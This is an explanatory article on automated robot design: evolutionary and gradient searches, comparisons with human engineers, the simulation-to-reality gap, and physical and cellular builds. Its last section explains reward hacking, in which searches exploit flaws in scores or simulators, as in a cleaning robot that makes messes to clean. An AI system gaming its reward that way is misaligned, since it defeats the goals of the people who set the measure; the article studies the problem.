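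Gradient descent through a differentiable simulator improves one design step by step, so it is not evolutionary. The solver that Wilhelm and colleagues used is not evolutionary either, and neither is the search that Cully's robot ran after it was damaged, although that search used a map produced by evolution. Reinforcement learning can also design bodies without evolution. Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this with a method named after a game in which one player leads and the other responds. When the method changes the body, it takes into account how the controller will adapt. They report more stable training and better final performance than with the standard version of the same algorithm.

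## Does automated search design robots faster and better than engineers do?

Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, write that human designers have determined almost every detail of every robot built so far, after months or years of sketching, prototyping and testing. Their own search designs a small walking robot in under 30 seconds. These times are not directly comparable, because an engineer's months include choosing the parts, building prototypes and finding out what the robot has to do, while the 30 seconds begin after somebody has chosen the parts, built a simulator and written the score. Whether search is faster therefore depends on whether that preparation is counted. The choice of human design for comparison also affects whether search produces the better robot.

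### The argument for an advantage

An automated search can test a hundred robot designs at once on a hundred processors, while a team with one prototype has to test its changes one after another.

Testing in simulation also saves time and labour. A simulated robot does not wear out or need charging, and nobody has to carry it back to the starting line. Floreano and Mondada's physical Khepera robot needed about 65 hours of driving to get through 100 generations. A faster computer would not have shortened this, because the robot had to drive in real time.

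The third argument is that engineers may choose designs out of habit. Matthews and colleagues point out that most mobile robots share a few body shapes, such as four-legged and humanoid, and a few materials, such as metal and plastic. Nobody has proved that these are the best choices for the robots' jobs. A search may try bodies that an engineer would never think of, as long as its encoding allows them.

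Finally, when the requirements change, people can edit the fitness function and run the search again, whereas an engineer may have to revisit a long chain of decisions.

But engineers can also use simulators and run tests in parallel. The main difference is how many tests each approach needs. An engineer who understands why walking robots fall over may need only a handful, while a blind search may need thousands or millions. If a search needs 10,000 times as many tests as an engineer, it saves time only if it runs them more than 10,000 times as fast.

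### How much practice fits into a day?

Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, give enough detail to put numbers on this. They searched for good ways to assemble walking robots out of identical modules. Each candidate body learned to walk in a simulator through 400,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The controller sends 20 commands a second, so one step is 0.05 seconds of robot time:

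400,000 × 0.05 s = 20,000 s ≈ 5.6 hours

Some of the controllers that they trained outside the search had a million steps, which is about 13.9 hours. The time for a whole search is roughly

T = (N × S × Δt) / (W × k)

N is the number of designs, S the number of training steps for each, and Δt the length of a step. W is the number of workers (computers or processors that each train one design at a time). Each worker runs at k times real-time speed, including the time it spends on learning. The table applies the formula to an imaginary search of 1,000 designs with 5.6 hours of practice each.

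| Workers | Speed of each worker | Time for 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | real time | 231 days |
| 20 | real time | 12 days |
| 20 | 10 times real time | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 times real time | 33 minutes |

The last row is misleading. If all 1,000 designs start training together, no result can influence the choice of another design, and the search amounts to guessing 1,000 times. An evolutionary algorithm must finish one generation before breeding the next. With 100 generations and the same amount of practice for each design, it would need at least 56 hours at ten times real time, even with unlimited computers.

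Yu and colleagues reduced the waiting by giving each worker a new design as soon as it finished the last one. Robots with few modules train faster, so their workers would otherwise have sat idle. The drawback is that the program has to choose some designs before others have finished training. To avoid duplicated work, it lowers the scores of candidates that closely resemble designs still in training.

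Simulation is not always faster than real time. The 30-second search ran ten tests, each covering about one second of robot time, so it took 30 seconds to simulate about ten. The search was quick because it needed so few tests.

### A walking robot in under 30 seconds

Matthews and colleagues start from a flat rectangular sheet, 20 by 14 cm in the simulator. It has 64 round holes, called voids, and 64 round patches of muscle, all in random positions. The search can move and resize the voids and move the muscles, which gives it 320 numbers to adjust.

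It adjusts them by gradient descent through a differentiable simulator. The voids allow it to remove and restore parts of the body, which gradient methods usually cannot do. The simulator treats the sheet as a grid of up to 2,816 particles, and a particle inside a void has the mass

m = (d / r)² × full mass

where d is its distance from the centre of the void and r is the void's radius. A particle halfway out has a quarter of its full mass. The simulator deletes any particle with less than a tenth, which clears the middle of the void out to about 0.32 of its radius. When a void grows a little, the particles in it become a little lighter, and the simulator can calculate how that affects the robot's speed. Voids that merge can open a gap in the sheet, and the material on either side of the gap becomes a leg.

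Devising this encoding took human ingenuity. When the researchers let the search adjust the particles directly, without voids, the robot's shape did not change and its score was significantly worse.

Each design attempt works as follows:

1. Simulate the robot for 1,024 steps of a millisecond each, while its muscles go through six cycles of contraction.
2. Calculate its average forward speed.
3. Work backwards through the simulation to find how each void and muscle affected that speed.
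4. Adjust all of them together, and simulate the new robot.

The first robot hardly moved. After nine revisions, which brought the total to ten simulations, it travelled 0.5 body lengths per second. The researchers repeated the process from 99 other random starting points, and the average final speed across all 100 runs was 0.45 body lengths per second. Most of the designs had two or three legs slanting backwards, although the score did not depend on having legs. The search did worse when it could change only part of the design. The average speed was 0.31 when it could change only the shape and 0.08 when it could change only the muscles.

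Matthews and colleagues also compared their method with evolution. They argue that evolutionary algorithms start with more than ten random robots, so in ten tests they can do no better than random search, which produced little or no forward movement. But ten tests give evolution no chance to select anything, and each gradient attempt takes extra computing for the backward pass. A more useful comparison is with earlier automated designs of physical robots, many of which took thousands or millions of simulated tests.

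None of this compares the method with an engineer. The researchers built the winning robot and compared it with a built version of the random design it had started from. Both were silicone models that moved as their air-filled muscles inflated and deflated. Over six runs of the winner and five of the random design, the winner moved significantly farther. This confirms that the design could still walk, but not that it kept its simulated speed of half a body length per second, which would be 2.5 cm per second for the 5 cm wide built robot. The air valve also worked at two cycles a second, compared with about six in the simulator.

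The researchers had already fixed the size of the sheet, the maximum number of voids, the number and size of the muscles, and a common rhythm for all the muscles. The robot had no sensors and had to move in only one direction over flat ground. Even so, making it took about 2.7 hours of curing and gluing, plus the time to print the moulds. According to *Evolved Robots Are Born to Run and Refuse to Die*, a Northwestern Engineering article about later work by the same laboratory, these earlier robots could only walk across a table.

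### Legged metamachines

The later study, by Yu and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. Its robots, called legged metamachines, are much more capable and are built from modules. Each module has two rods that meet at a sphere containing a motor, a battery and a circuit board. A module is 62 cm long when fully extended and can roll, turn and jump on its own with only one motor. In a larger robot, it can serve as a leg, a tail or part of a spine.

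Each module has 18 docking points where it can bolt to another module. A point on one module can join a point on another in three orientations, so there are 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 ways to connect two modules. Yu and colleagues removed those in which the modules would collide and counted identical robots only once, which left 435 two-module bodies.

For larger robots they use an estimate. A robot with N modules has about 16N free docks. A new module can attach to each of them by any of its own 18 docks, in three orientations, so there are about 16N × 18 × 3 = 864N ways to add it. The modules are interchangeable, so many of the results are the same robot, and dividing by N + 1 corrects for this. Repeating the step gives

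number of bodies with N modules ≈ 864^(N − 1) / N

With five modules, there are about 1.1 × 10¹¹ possible bodies. Giving each one 5.6 hours of practice would take about 70 million years of robot time, so the search must be selective about which bodies it tests.

#### How the search worked

Yu and colleagues describe the body of a robot with up to five modules as a list of 16 whole numbers that shows which docks connect. They generated 500,000 random bodies and trained a variational autoencoder to compress each list into eight numbers. About 74% of random points in this eight-number space decode to a body that was not among the 500,000 examples.

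They searched the code with Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each test is expensive. It relies on a Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model that Cully's damaged robot used to predict the speed of its gaits. The model predicts the score of an untested body and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then looks for the body with the highest *expected improvement*:

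EI(z) = average of max(0, f(z) − f_best)

Here z is a point in the code, f(z) is the score its body might get, and f_best is the best score so far. The average weights each possible score by its probability under the model. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A body that will certainly score 11 has an expected improvement of 1. A body that is equally likely to score 8 or 14 has an expected improvement of 2, because a score of 8 counts as zero improvement, so the program tests this riskier body first.

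The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Pick a promising point in the code and decode it into a body.
2. Try 4,096 random starting poses with simple rhythmic motor signals, and keep the best pose.
3. Train a controller for that body by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the result to the statistical model and return to step 1.

When Yu and colleagues ran Bayesian optimisation on the uncompressed description of the bodies instead, it found worse designs.

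According to Northwestern Engineering's article, the algorithm "bred" new designs by combining or mutating earlier ones. The article also quotes Sam Kriegman, who led the study, describing a Darwinian process of mutation and selection. But the paper's methods describe Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose the point that generates each new body, rather than altering a copy of a parent. There is no inheritance, so the search is not evolutionary in the sense used here. The metamachines are good evidence for automated design, but they do not show that mutation and crossover would have found the same bodies.

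#### Which bodies did people design?

Yu and colleagues built three of the bodies the search found, which had three, four and five modules. On flat ground, the three-module robot was the fastest and the five-module robot the slowest, as in simulation.

The fastest of the three robots, which had three modules, also had the most human guidance. It came from a search in which the researchers, inspired by legged animals, added rules favouring tall, symmetrical bodies with paired legs. The other two robots came from searches without these rules. This is some evidence against the idea that search does well because it ignores familiar shapes. But the robots also differed in their number of modules, so their ranking can't show how much the rules helped.

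The most striking tests used a four-legged robot that the researchers had designed by hand from five modules. To make it resistant to damage, they trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for robots that had lost one, two or four limbs. They then trained a single neural network to imitate all of these controllers, using about 360 million time steps of their behaviour, or about 5,000 hours at 20 steps a second. The network's input doesn't specify which modules are missing, so it has to determine how to move from recent sensor readings and motor commands.

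The robot moved farther with this network than with its original controller after losing one hind limb, after losing both, and when only one module was left. When the robot was intact, the distances did not differ significantly. This is strong evidence for learned control and for building robots out of self-sufficient modules. A person designed this robot's body, so the result is not evidence that a search can design tougher bodies than people can.

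The main demonstration of acrobatics also used the hand-designed robot, although the three bodies found by the search learned to turn in mid-air and right themselves too. When the researchers compressed the hand-designed body into the eight-number code and decoded it, they got a robot with a longer spine and only one hind leg. The search may therefore have been unable to find the body they chose for their damage tests.

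### An antenna for three small spacecraft

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission offers a more direct test of search against engineering, though for an antenna rather than a robot. An evolved antenna design was compared with a professional one, and a later evolved design flew in space. NASA launched the mission's three small satellites on 22 March 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*.

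The satellites needed an antenna with a wide beam that would work over a wide band of frequencies and transmit circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. This combination is hard to achieve. The NASA team limited the search to wire antennas with a single feed. They ran two evolutionary algorithms, which described the antenna differently and used different fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each.

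The mission's contractor had designed its own antenna by hand, a quadrifilar helix, which consists of four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues reported that their evolved antenna had advantages over it in power consumption, fabrication time, complexity and performance. These criteria matter to a customer, but the team was assessing an antenna it had developed itself.

*Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) explains that a new launch vehicle then put the mission into a much lower orbit, so the antenna had to meet new specifications. The evolved antennas were already being tested for flight. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness functions, and ran them again. NASA Tech Briefs reported that within a month they had designed, prototyped and tested two new antennas. The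 earlier evolved antenna had four symmetrical arms, whereas Lohn and Linden's team describe a single wire. NASA approved one of the new designs for the mission, and it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

Of these cases, this one best supports the claim that a search is easy to run again. The month included making physical prototypes as well as computing. But the team started with working algorithms, a simulator, and experience of building the previous antennas. To call the redesign faster than an engineer's, we would also need to know how long the contractor would have taken to revise the helix.

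An antenna is also simpler to evolve than a walking robot. It has no controller, so the search can evaluate each shape without first training one, and the simulation doesn't have to model contact with the ground, which is hard to do accurately.

### Can a language model write a better score than an expert?

In all these cases people wrote the score, which can take a lot of work. The reward for the walking metamachines has six terms with hand-set weights. It favours moving forward at 0.6 metres per second without turning, and penalises jerky commands, joints that touch the floor, and motors that spin or accelerate too fast. Yu and colleagues also had to change the weights during training. If the term for not turning had too much weight at the start, a robot could get stuck standing still, since that also avoids turning.

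*Eureka* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model, GPT-4, to do this work. The robot's body stays the same. The model writes several reward functions as code, and reinforcement learning trains a controller with each one. The system then gives the model a summary of the training, called *reward reflection*, which the model uses to improve the best reward function. After several rounds, the system keeps the reward function that produced the best controller.

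Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one simulated set, Isaac, and on 15 of the 20 tasks in another, Dexterity. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. It also did better than L2R, an earlier language-model method, even when both tried the same number of rewards and L2R could use some components of the human ones.

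Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human rewards, yet produced better controllers. Two reward functions correlate strongly if they tend to produce high and low scores at the same moments in a robot's behaviour. The weak correlation means that Eureka was often rewarding something different rather than refining the expert's formula. This is stronger evidence than the metamachines that a search can find solutions outside the habits of human designers.

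However, "human level" here means the level of particular reward functions that people wrote, not the best they could write. Eureka tests many reward functions by training a controller with each, then keeps the best one. An expert with the same computing budget could do the same and might catch up. People also still had to supply the robot, the simulator, the task and a way to measure success.

Some later systems use language models to write the reward and change the robot's body together. One of them, Debate2Create, showed a large gain on the Ant robot, but the gain shrank sharply when another group reran it. So the size of an advantage over human-written rewards can depend a good deal on who runs the comparison and how.

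### When does automation save time?

A fair comparison has to include preparation, but a team may be able to use the same preparation many times. The average time per robot is then

time per robot = P / n + D + B

P is the time to prepare the parts, simulator and score, and n is the number of robots that share this preparation. D is the time for one search, and B is the time to build and test the result.

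Suppose that preparation takes 180 days, a search one day, and building and testing seven days, while engineers need 60 days for each robot. The first automated robot takes 188 days, about three times as long as the engineers' robot. If four robots share the preparation, the average falls to 53 days, which is faster than the engineers, although engineers also get faster when they design a series of similar machines. In this invented example, shortening the search from a day to 30 seconds would make almost no difference to the total.

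The NASA redesign was quick because the team had already completed most of P. Morphological pretraining works on the same principle, since one long training session serves many later searches. Eureka instead reduces P itself by writing the reward automatically.

### Why are most robot bodies still designed by hand?

Yu and colleagues observed in early 2026 that people had defined the bodies of all the legged robots deployed until then. Many of these robots use learned controllers, so their makers do not object to automated methods in general. There are several likely reasons automation has gone further with controllers than with bodies.

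One is that a manufacturer may design a body once and sell thousands of copies. In the formula above, n is then 1, and a few extra months of engineering cost little per robot sold. A company can also send a better controller to every existing robot as a software update, whereas a better body requires new parts, tests and spares. Automated body design would pay off sooner for the custom machines that Matthews and colleagues have in mind, which would have a different body for every task.

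Another reason is how designs are scored. *Bio-Inspired Optimization in Soft Robot Design*, a review of the field, notes that locomotion suits evolutionary methods because speed, distance and energy use are easy to evaluate in simulation. Customers also want a robot that is safe, reliable and useful for several jobs. Matthews and colleagues think their method could in principle be extended to many such qualities and behaviours at once, but they consider this an unsolved problem.

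Matthews and colleagues warn that moving holes and muscles around in a soft sheet may not carry over easily to the metals and rotary motors that most commercial robots are made of. The metamachines do use rotary motors, but people designed the module that contains them, and the search decided only how to connect the modules.

Companies would have a stronger reason to change if searched bodies regularly beat expert ones. A convincing test would give engineers and a search the same parts, simulator, task and budget, and then build both results. The recent comparisons described so far don't meet this standard. Debate2Create and LACE-CRAFT compare their designs with the standard bodies that come with simulated benchmark tasks, which weren't designed for top performance. Yu and colleagues came closer, because their hand-designed robot and their searched five-module robot use the same parts, but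 they reported a speed ranking for only the three searched bodies.

Engineers already use search for part of the design of conventional robots. *Optimal Design to Improve the Performance of Impact Resistance and Obstacle Surmounting* applies a genetic algorithm to the legs of a walking robot, and gives ANYmal, BigDog and Unitree's Go1 as examples of robots with multi-link legs. People choose the mechanism, such as a leg with a parallelogram linkage, and the algorithm adjusts the lengths of the links and the impact torque, the twisting load on a joint when the foot hits something.

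## What happens when evolved designs are built and run in the real world?

Most of the searches described so far scored their designs in simulation. Once built, these designs usually perform differently, and often worse. Roboticists call this difference the *reality gap*. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) traces it to simulators, which unavoidably leave out most of the world and model the rest inaccurately.

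### Where simulators go wrong

Much of the trouble with running evolved designs in the real world comes from contact with the ground. In the usual model of friction, a foot grips until its sideways push exceeds the load it carries multiplied by the coefficient of friction. Suppose a foot carries a load of 10 newtons and pushes sideways with 6 newtons. If the simulator sets the coefficient at 0.8, the limit is 8 newtons and the foot grips. On a smoother real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 4 newtons and the foot slides.

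A real motor also responds slightly late to a command. For a leg that swings twice a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds is a tenth of the cycle, which may make the foot land too late to stop a fall. Real parts bend under load, which changes where a foot lands and how hard it pushes, but many simulators treat them as rigid. Real sensors give slightly different readings of the same wall. In a simulator without this noise, a controller can come to depend on a narrow range of readings that the real sensor rarely produces.

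### Why selection widens the gap

These errors affect an engineer's simulated designs too, but a search compares a great many designs and keeps whichever has the highest simulated score. Some designs score well because they are good, and others because the simulator's errors happen to favour them. In symbols,

S = R + E

where S is the simulated score, R is the real performance and E is the simulator's error for that design. A search that selects for high S selects for high R and high E together.

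Suppose that real distances average 50 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that the simulator's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the best design should on average turn out like this:

| Designs tested | Simulated distance of the winner (cm) | Real distance of the winner (cm) | Gap (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 64 | 3 |
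| 1,000 | 86 | 79 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 89 | 10 |

In this example, a longer search still finds a better robot, but the robot's score exceeds its real performance by more. The problem can be worse with evolution, because offspring inherit whatever earned their parents' scores. If a body gains speed from an unrealistically sticky floor, some of its mutated copies will depend on that grip even more. Simulator errors are also a common source of exploits, which are designs that score well in ways their makers did not intend.

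### GOLEM: from simulation to 3D printer

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) measured the gap between simulation and reality for whole robots, including their bodies. As far as Lipson and Pollack knew, their GOLEM project was the first to connect artificial evolution to automatic construction.

The robots were made of bars, ball joints, artificial neurons and linear actuators, which lengthen or shorten a bar. They had no sensors, so they could only repeat a pattern of movement. Each run began with 200 empty robots. Mutations could add a bar, split one in two, change its length or turn one into an actuator by connecting it to a neuron. Fitness was the net distance the robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of the neural network. Usually nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a robot first needed an actuator connected to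 a neural network with a changing output. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations.

Lipson and Pollack tried to keep the gap between simulation and reality small. Their simulator allowed only slow movements in which the robot was stable at every instant, because these are easier to reproduce than jumps, and they added noise to the simulation. A program then converted selected winners into solid models, and a commercial 3D printer made each body in one piece, with its ball joints already assembled. People snapped in the motors.

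| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Measured distance, adjusted for scale (cm) | Measured as a share of simulated | Printing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | almost 100% | 22 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% | 12 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% | 18 |

The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so the table scales up their distances; the tetrahedron actually moved 35 cm. Lipson and Pollack concluded that the machines had faithfully reproduced their simulated ancestors' behaviour. All three did move by the same mechanism as in simulation, but two covered well under half the predicted distance, mainly because their limbs slipped. Lipson and Pollack blamed an unrealistic friction model.

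Of the three robots, the tetrahedron had the lowest simulated score but went the farthest in reality. We would expect this if the higher scores came partly from simulator errors, but three robots are too few to establish that.

### Minimal simulations

A more accurate simulator would help, but it takes longer to program and run. Adding noise to the simulation can also backfire. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a detailed simulation of the Khepera robot using measured values. When they gave it more noise than the real robot has, controllers evolved that used the extra noise to score well, and these failed badly on the real robot.

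Jakobi concluded that the noise had been too dependable, because it was present in every trial. His alternative, the *minimal simulation*, works as follows:

1. List the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and model them roughly.
2. Change everything else at random from one trial to the next, so widely that no controller can score well consistently by relying on it.
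3. Change the listed interactions too, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong.
4. Score each controller on several trials, so that only dependable ones do well.

Jakobi tested this on a memory task. A Khepera robot drove down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards the same side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator, which had about 300 lines of code, did not model the junction. Instead, the simulated robot drove down an endless corridor until the program suddenly moved it to the middle of a second corridor, turned through 90 degrees. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. The program therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so controllers had to ignore them to succeed. It also varied the width of the corridors between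 13 and 23 cm and added an error of up to 1 cm per second to the wheel speeds.

Evolving good controllers took around 1,000 generations and four hours of computing. The same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then put one of the evolved networks on a real Khepera robot, and the robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

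A second experiment used the Sussex gantry robot, which had to approach a triangle rather than a square. Controllers evolved on the physical gantry had been about 80% reliable in suitable lighting, but failed completely when researchers hung up lamps that flashed at different rates. In Jakobi's simulation, a camera pixel showing a white shape had a brightness of 14 or 15, one showing the black wall had anything from 0 to 13, and one showing the floor or ceiling could have any value. He reports that the resulting controllers were extremely robust on the real gantry, even under very noisy conditions. A crude simulator with the right variation therefore produced more robust behaviour than selection on the real machine, which had taken place under a narrow range of lighting.

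The method needs a person who can work out what the task requires. If that person leaves out too much or adds too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. Each extra source of variation also means more trials per controller, which is a serious drawback for a complicated robot.

### Scoring designs on how well they transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux proposed a different remedy in 2013, the *transferability approach*. They suspected that doing well in simulation can conflict with working in reality. A fast running gait, for example, depends on exactly how the robot's mass is distributed, so a small simulator error that a slow walk can tolerate can make a running robot fall.

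Their search therefore scores each controller on its simulated performance and its predicted *disparity*, the difference between its behaviour in simulation and on the real robot. To predict disparity, the researchers run a few controllers on the robot, measure their disparity, and fit a statistical model that estimates it for similar controllers. The search then looks for controllers with high performance and low disparity. After only about ten physical tests, it found controllers that worked well on a real small wheeled robot and a real four-legged one.

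This approach doesn't require anyone to know in advance which parts of the simulator are wrong. But it needs a working robot during the search, which is easy to arrange when only the controller changes. If the body changes too, each physical test requires building another robot.

### Domain randomisation

Many roboticists now use *domain randomisation*, which is close to Jakobi's method but usually goes with reinforcement learning. Before each practice run, the program draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, motor delay and sensor noise. The aim is to maximise

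J(π) = average of R(π, ξ) over random values of ξ

where π is the controller, ξ is one set of physical properties and R is the reward the controller earns under them.

Walker I, the imaginary walker from the first section, shows how this affects a design. It takes 1.5 steps a second, each 0.4 leg lengths long, and in simulation it topples after two seconds if its leg length in centimetres times its steps per second exceeds 50. A search that varies only leg length will settle on legs of about 33.3 cm, just below the limit, and the simulated walker will cover 200 cm. If the real limit is 45, a walker built to this design will topple after covering 40 cm.

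Now suppose the program draws a new limit between 40 and 60 for every trial. The walker with 33.3 cm legs falls about half the time and averages 120 cm. One with 26.6 cm legs never falls and covers 160 cm, so the search selects it instead. This walker covers a fifth less than the best possible distance, but it works anywhere in the range. Its shorter legs offer no protection if the true limit is 35, because the trials didn't include that value.

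Controllers trained entirely in simulation can now operate quite complicated machines, such as Yu and colleagues' metamachines, which moved around outdoors without any fine-tuning.

### Evolution without a simulator

Researchers can avoid the reality gap by testing every design physically, as Floreano and Mondada did with the Khepera's controllers. In 2015, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida extended this approach to robot bodies in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*. They used an industrial robot arm to build each robot from motorised cubes and plain wooden ones.

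Each robot's genotype is a list of building instructions. Each gene specifies how the arm should turn the half-built robot, which cube to pick up and where to glue it on top. If the cube has a motor, the gene also sets the motor's movement. The finished robot goes to a test area, where an overhead camera measures how far it travels in four or eight seconds.

The researchers tested 500 designs in five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. About 96% of the builds succeeded, and a failed build received a fitness of zero. In one experiment on soft foam, the average speed of the three best robots rose from 2.8 cm per second in the first generation to 6.7 in the last. Two other experiments got stuck with very simple bodies at 2.9 cm per second. The highest final speed was 7.2 cm per second, but that experiment started from designs that had done well earlier, and a person steadied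 unstable robots while the arm built them.

The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* reports that designing, building and testing each robot took about 10 minutes. At that rate, 100 robots take about 17 hours. People took the robots apart and cleaned off the glue after each test, which weakens the article's claim that the process was free of human intervention. Its claim that the process was more successful than simulation is also poorly supported, because the experiments did not include a rival search in simulation.

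Physical tests are also noisy. The best robots passed unchanged into the next generation but did not always repeat their scores. To reduce the influence of luck, Brodbeck and colleagues tested each robot five times in one experiment, and in another they built each design three times with the motors swapped around.

The arm also restricted the robots' bodies. It could not grip anything heavier than 550 grams, which meant at most three motorised cubes, and each robot had to stand without support at every stage of construction. A program checked every new genotype for problems like these before the arm started building. It rejected about 19% of mutants of one-cube robots and 55% of mutants of three-cube robots, so buildable designs were harder to find for larger robots.

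#### A fabricator for robots with sensors

Brodbeck's robots had no sensors. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which built its fabricator in Bristol, aimed to make more complete robots. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) lists the project's hands-free construction of robots with sensors as a landmark of 2019.

An automated facility can build robots from evolved designs. Each robot's genotype specifies the shapes of its 3D-printed body parts, the number and position of its ready-made components, and its control software. Robot arms collect the printed parts, fetch the components from a store and assemble the robot. The system then installs the software and switches the robot on.

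The ready-made components were necessary because, as of 2021, no 3D printer could produce a complete working robot with its processor, battery, sensors and actuators. Selection could therefore change where a motor was placed but could not produce a new kind of motor. Eiben and colleagues expected this limit to be temporary.

### Xenobots: when a whole batch cannot transfer

A search can also design machines made of living cells, which are harder to simulate and shape than plastic. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved small bodies made of passive and contracting voxels, then built them from the skin and heart-muscle cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. These organisms became known as xenobots.

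The first round of evolution selected for movement on simulated dry land and let the search fine-tune the timing of every muscle voxel. It produced fast designs with powerful, bounding gaits that kept them completely off the ground 47% of the time. The real organisms sit in water at the bottom of a dish and never leave the bottom, so the available building method could not reproduce any of these gaits.

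The researchers corrected the simulator by adding drag and weakening gravity to imitate buoyancy. They also gave each muscle voxel random timing, so that a design could not depend on precise coordination. In the second round, the designs touched the ground 93% of the time on average, up from 53% in the first.

The researchers ran the evolutionary algorithm 100 times from different starting populations and took the best design from each run. They then narrowed the set with two filters. The first ranked the designs by how well they kept moving when the muscle timing changed at random. The second removed designs that were more than half muscle, because these would use a lot of energy and leave little room for other kinds of cell. It also removed designs with notches narrower than 100 micrometres, because living tissue tends to close them.

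A person shaped the tissue with forceps and a heated wire 13 micrometres thick. The researchers also suppressed the tiny beating hairs, called cilia, that frog skin normally grows, because cilia would have moved the xenobots along and the simulator did not model them.

For the main test, the researchers built six organisms to one design and recorded 27 ten-minute runs. The organisms moved in the direction that the simulation predicted. They moved significantly less when turned upside down, as in simulation, so the evolved shape and the arrangement of muscle mattered. This is good evidence that one design transferred from simulation to reality, though matching the direction of movement is a weaker result than matching its speed. The heart cells in the real organisms also began to contract in step spontaneously, an advantage that the simulated organisms lacked.

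### How manufacture affects the speed advantage

Building a robot can take far longer than searching for its design, as it did for Matthews and colleagues, whose search took 30 seconds. Printing GOLEM's three robots took 52 hours in total.

The time required depends mainly on the number of designs to build. Brodbeck's arm takes 10 minutes per design, so it would need almost two years of continuous work to test 100,000 designs, about as many as one GOLEM run evaluated. Printing that many robots at GOLEM's average of 17 hours each would take one printer almost 200 years. More machines would shorten this, but most projects will have to do most of their selection in simulation. Brodbeck and colleagues suggest using a simulator to pick promising candidates for physical tests.

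Engineers have to build prototypes too. Suppose a search takes one hour, engineers spend 100 hours on the same design, and each prototype takes 50 hours to build and test. With one prototype each, the total is 51 hours for the search and 150 hours for the engineers, so the search is about three times as fast.

Poor transfer can remove even that advantage. If each searched design has a one-in-four chance of working when built, the search will need an average of four prototypes and 201 hours in total, while engineers who get their design right on the second prototype would finish in 200 hours.

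## Why do evolved designs exploit loopholes in their goals?

An evolutionary algorithm ranks designs by their scores, regardless of how they earned them. The imaginary walker from the first section shows how this can go wrong. It topples if its legs are too long for its pace, but the distance it covered before the fall still counts. At 1.5 steps per second and a reach of 0.4, the best walker that stays upright has legs of 33.3 cm and covers 200 cm. A walker with two-metre legs covers 240 cm before falling over, so the computer would keep it and delete the upright one.

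An engineer would immediately reject the two-metre legs because a walking robot should still be standing at the end of the trial, but the fitness function didn't include that requirement. A fitness function approximates what people want. It usually works for the kinds of design they had in mind when they wrote it, but a search also applies it to designs they never imagined, for which it may fail.

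In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare the exploitation of loopholes by evolved designs with two principles from the social sciences, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. Both hold that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. A school might raise its exam results, for example, by neglecting everything that isn't in the exam. Unlike the school, an evolutionary algorithm can find a loophole by chance, without anyone having to think of it.

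Researchers also call exploiting these loopholes *reward hacking*. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), by Joel Lehman, distinguishes it from a harmful side effect, in which the robot does its job but causes damage along the way. Lehman's example of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes to clean.

### Why longer searches find more exploits

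Suppose that one design in a million exploits a flaw in the score or the simulator. If a computer tests n designs at random, the chance that it finds at least one exploit is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is one in a million. With 100 designs, P is about 0.01%. With a million designs, it is about 63%.

The effect on the final design can be severe. As the previous section showed, the best of many simulated scores usually owes part of its lead to luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In that section's example, real distances had a standard deviation of 10 cm and errors one of 5 cm, so luck accounted for a fifth of the winner's lead over the average design:

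5² / (10² + 5²) = 0.2

With errors of that kind, a longer search still finds a better robot. An exploit is a rare but very large error, and it can make a longer search find a worse one. The table shows the same example with a one-in-a-million exploit added. A design that uses the exploit outscores all others in simulation but doesn't move at all when built.

| Designs tested | Chance of finding an exploit | Winner's average real distance without the flaw (cm) | Winner's average real distance with the flaw (cm) |
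|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 72 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 84 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 89 | 81 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 94 | 34 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 97 | 0 |

Real searches usually find exploits more easily than random testing would, because they build on designs that have already scored well. Suppose an exploit needs three changes to a design, each with a chance of one in 100. Random testing has to produce all three at once, which takes about a million attempts. If each change raises the score a little by itself, an evolutionary algorithm can keep the first, then add the second and the third, which takes about 300 attempts. Descendants of the design with the exploit then take over the population.

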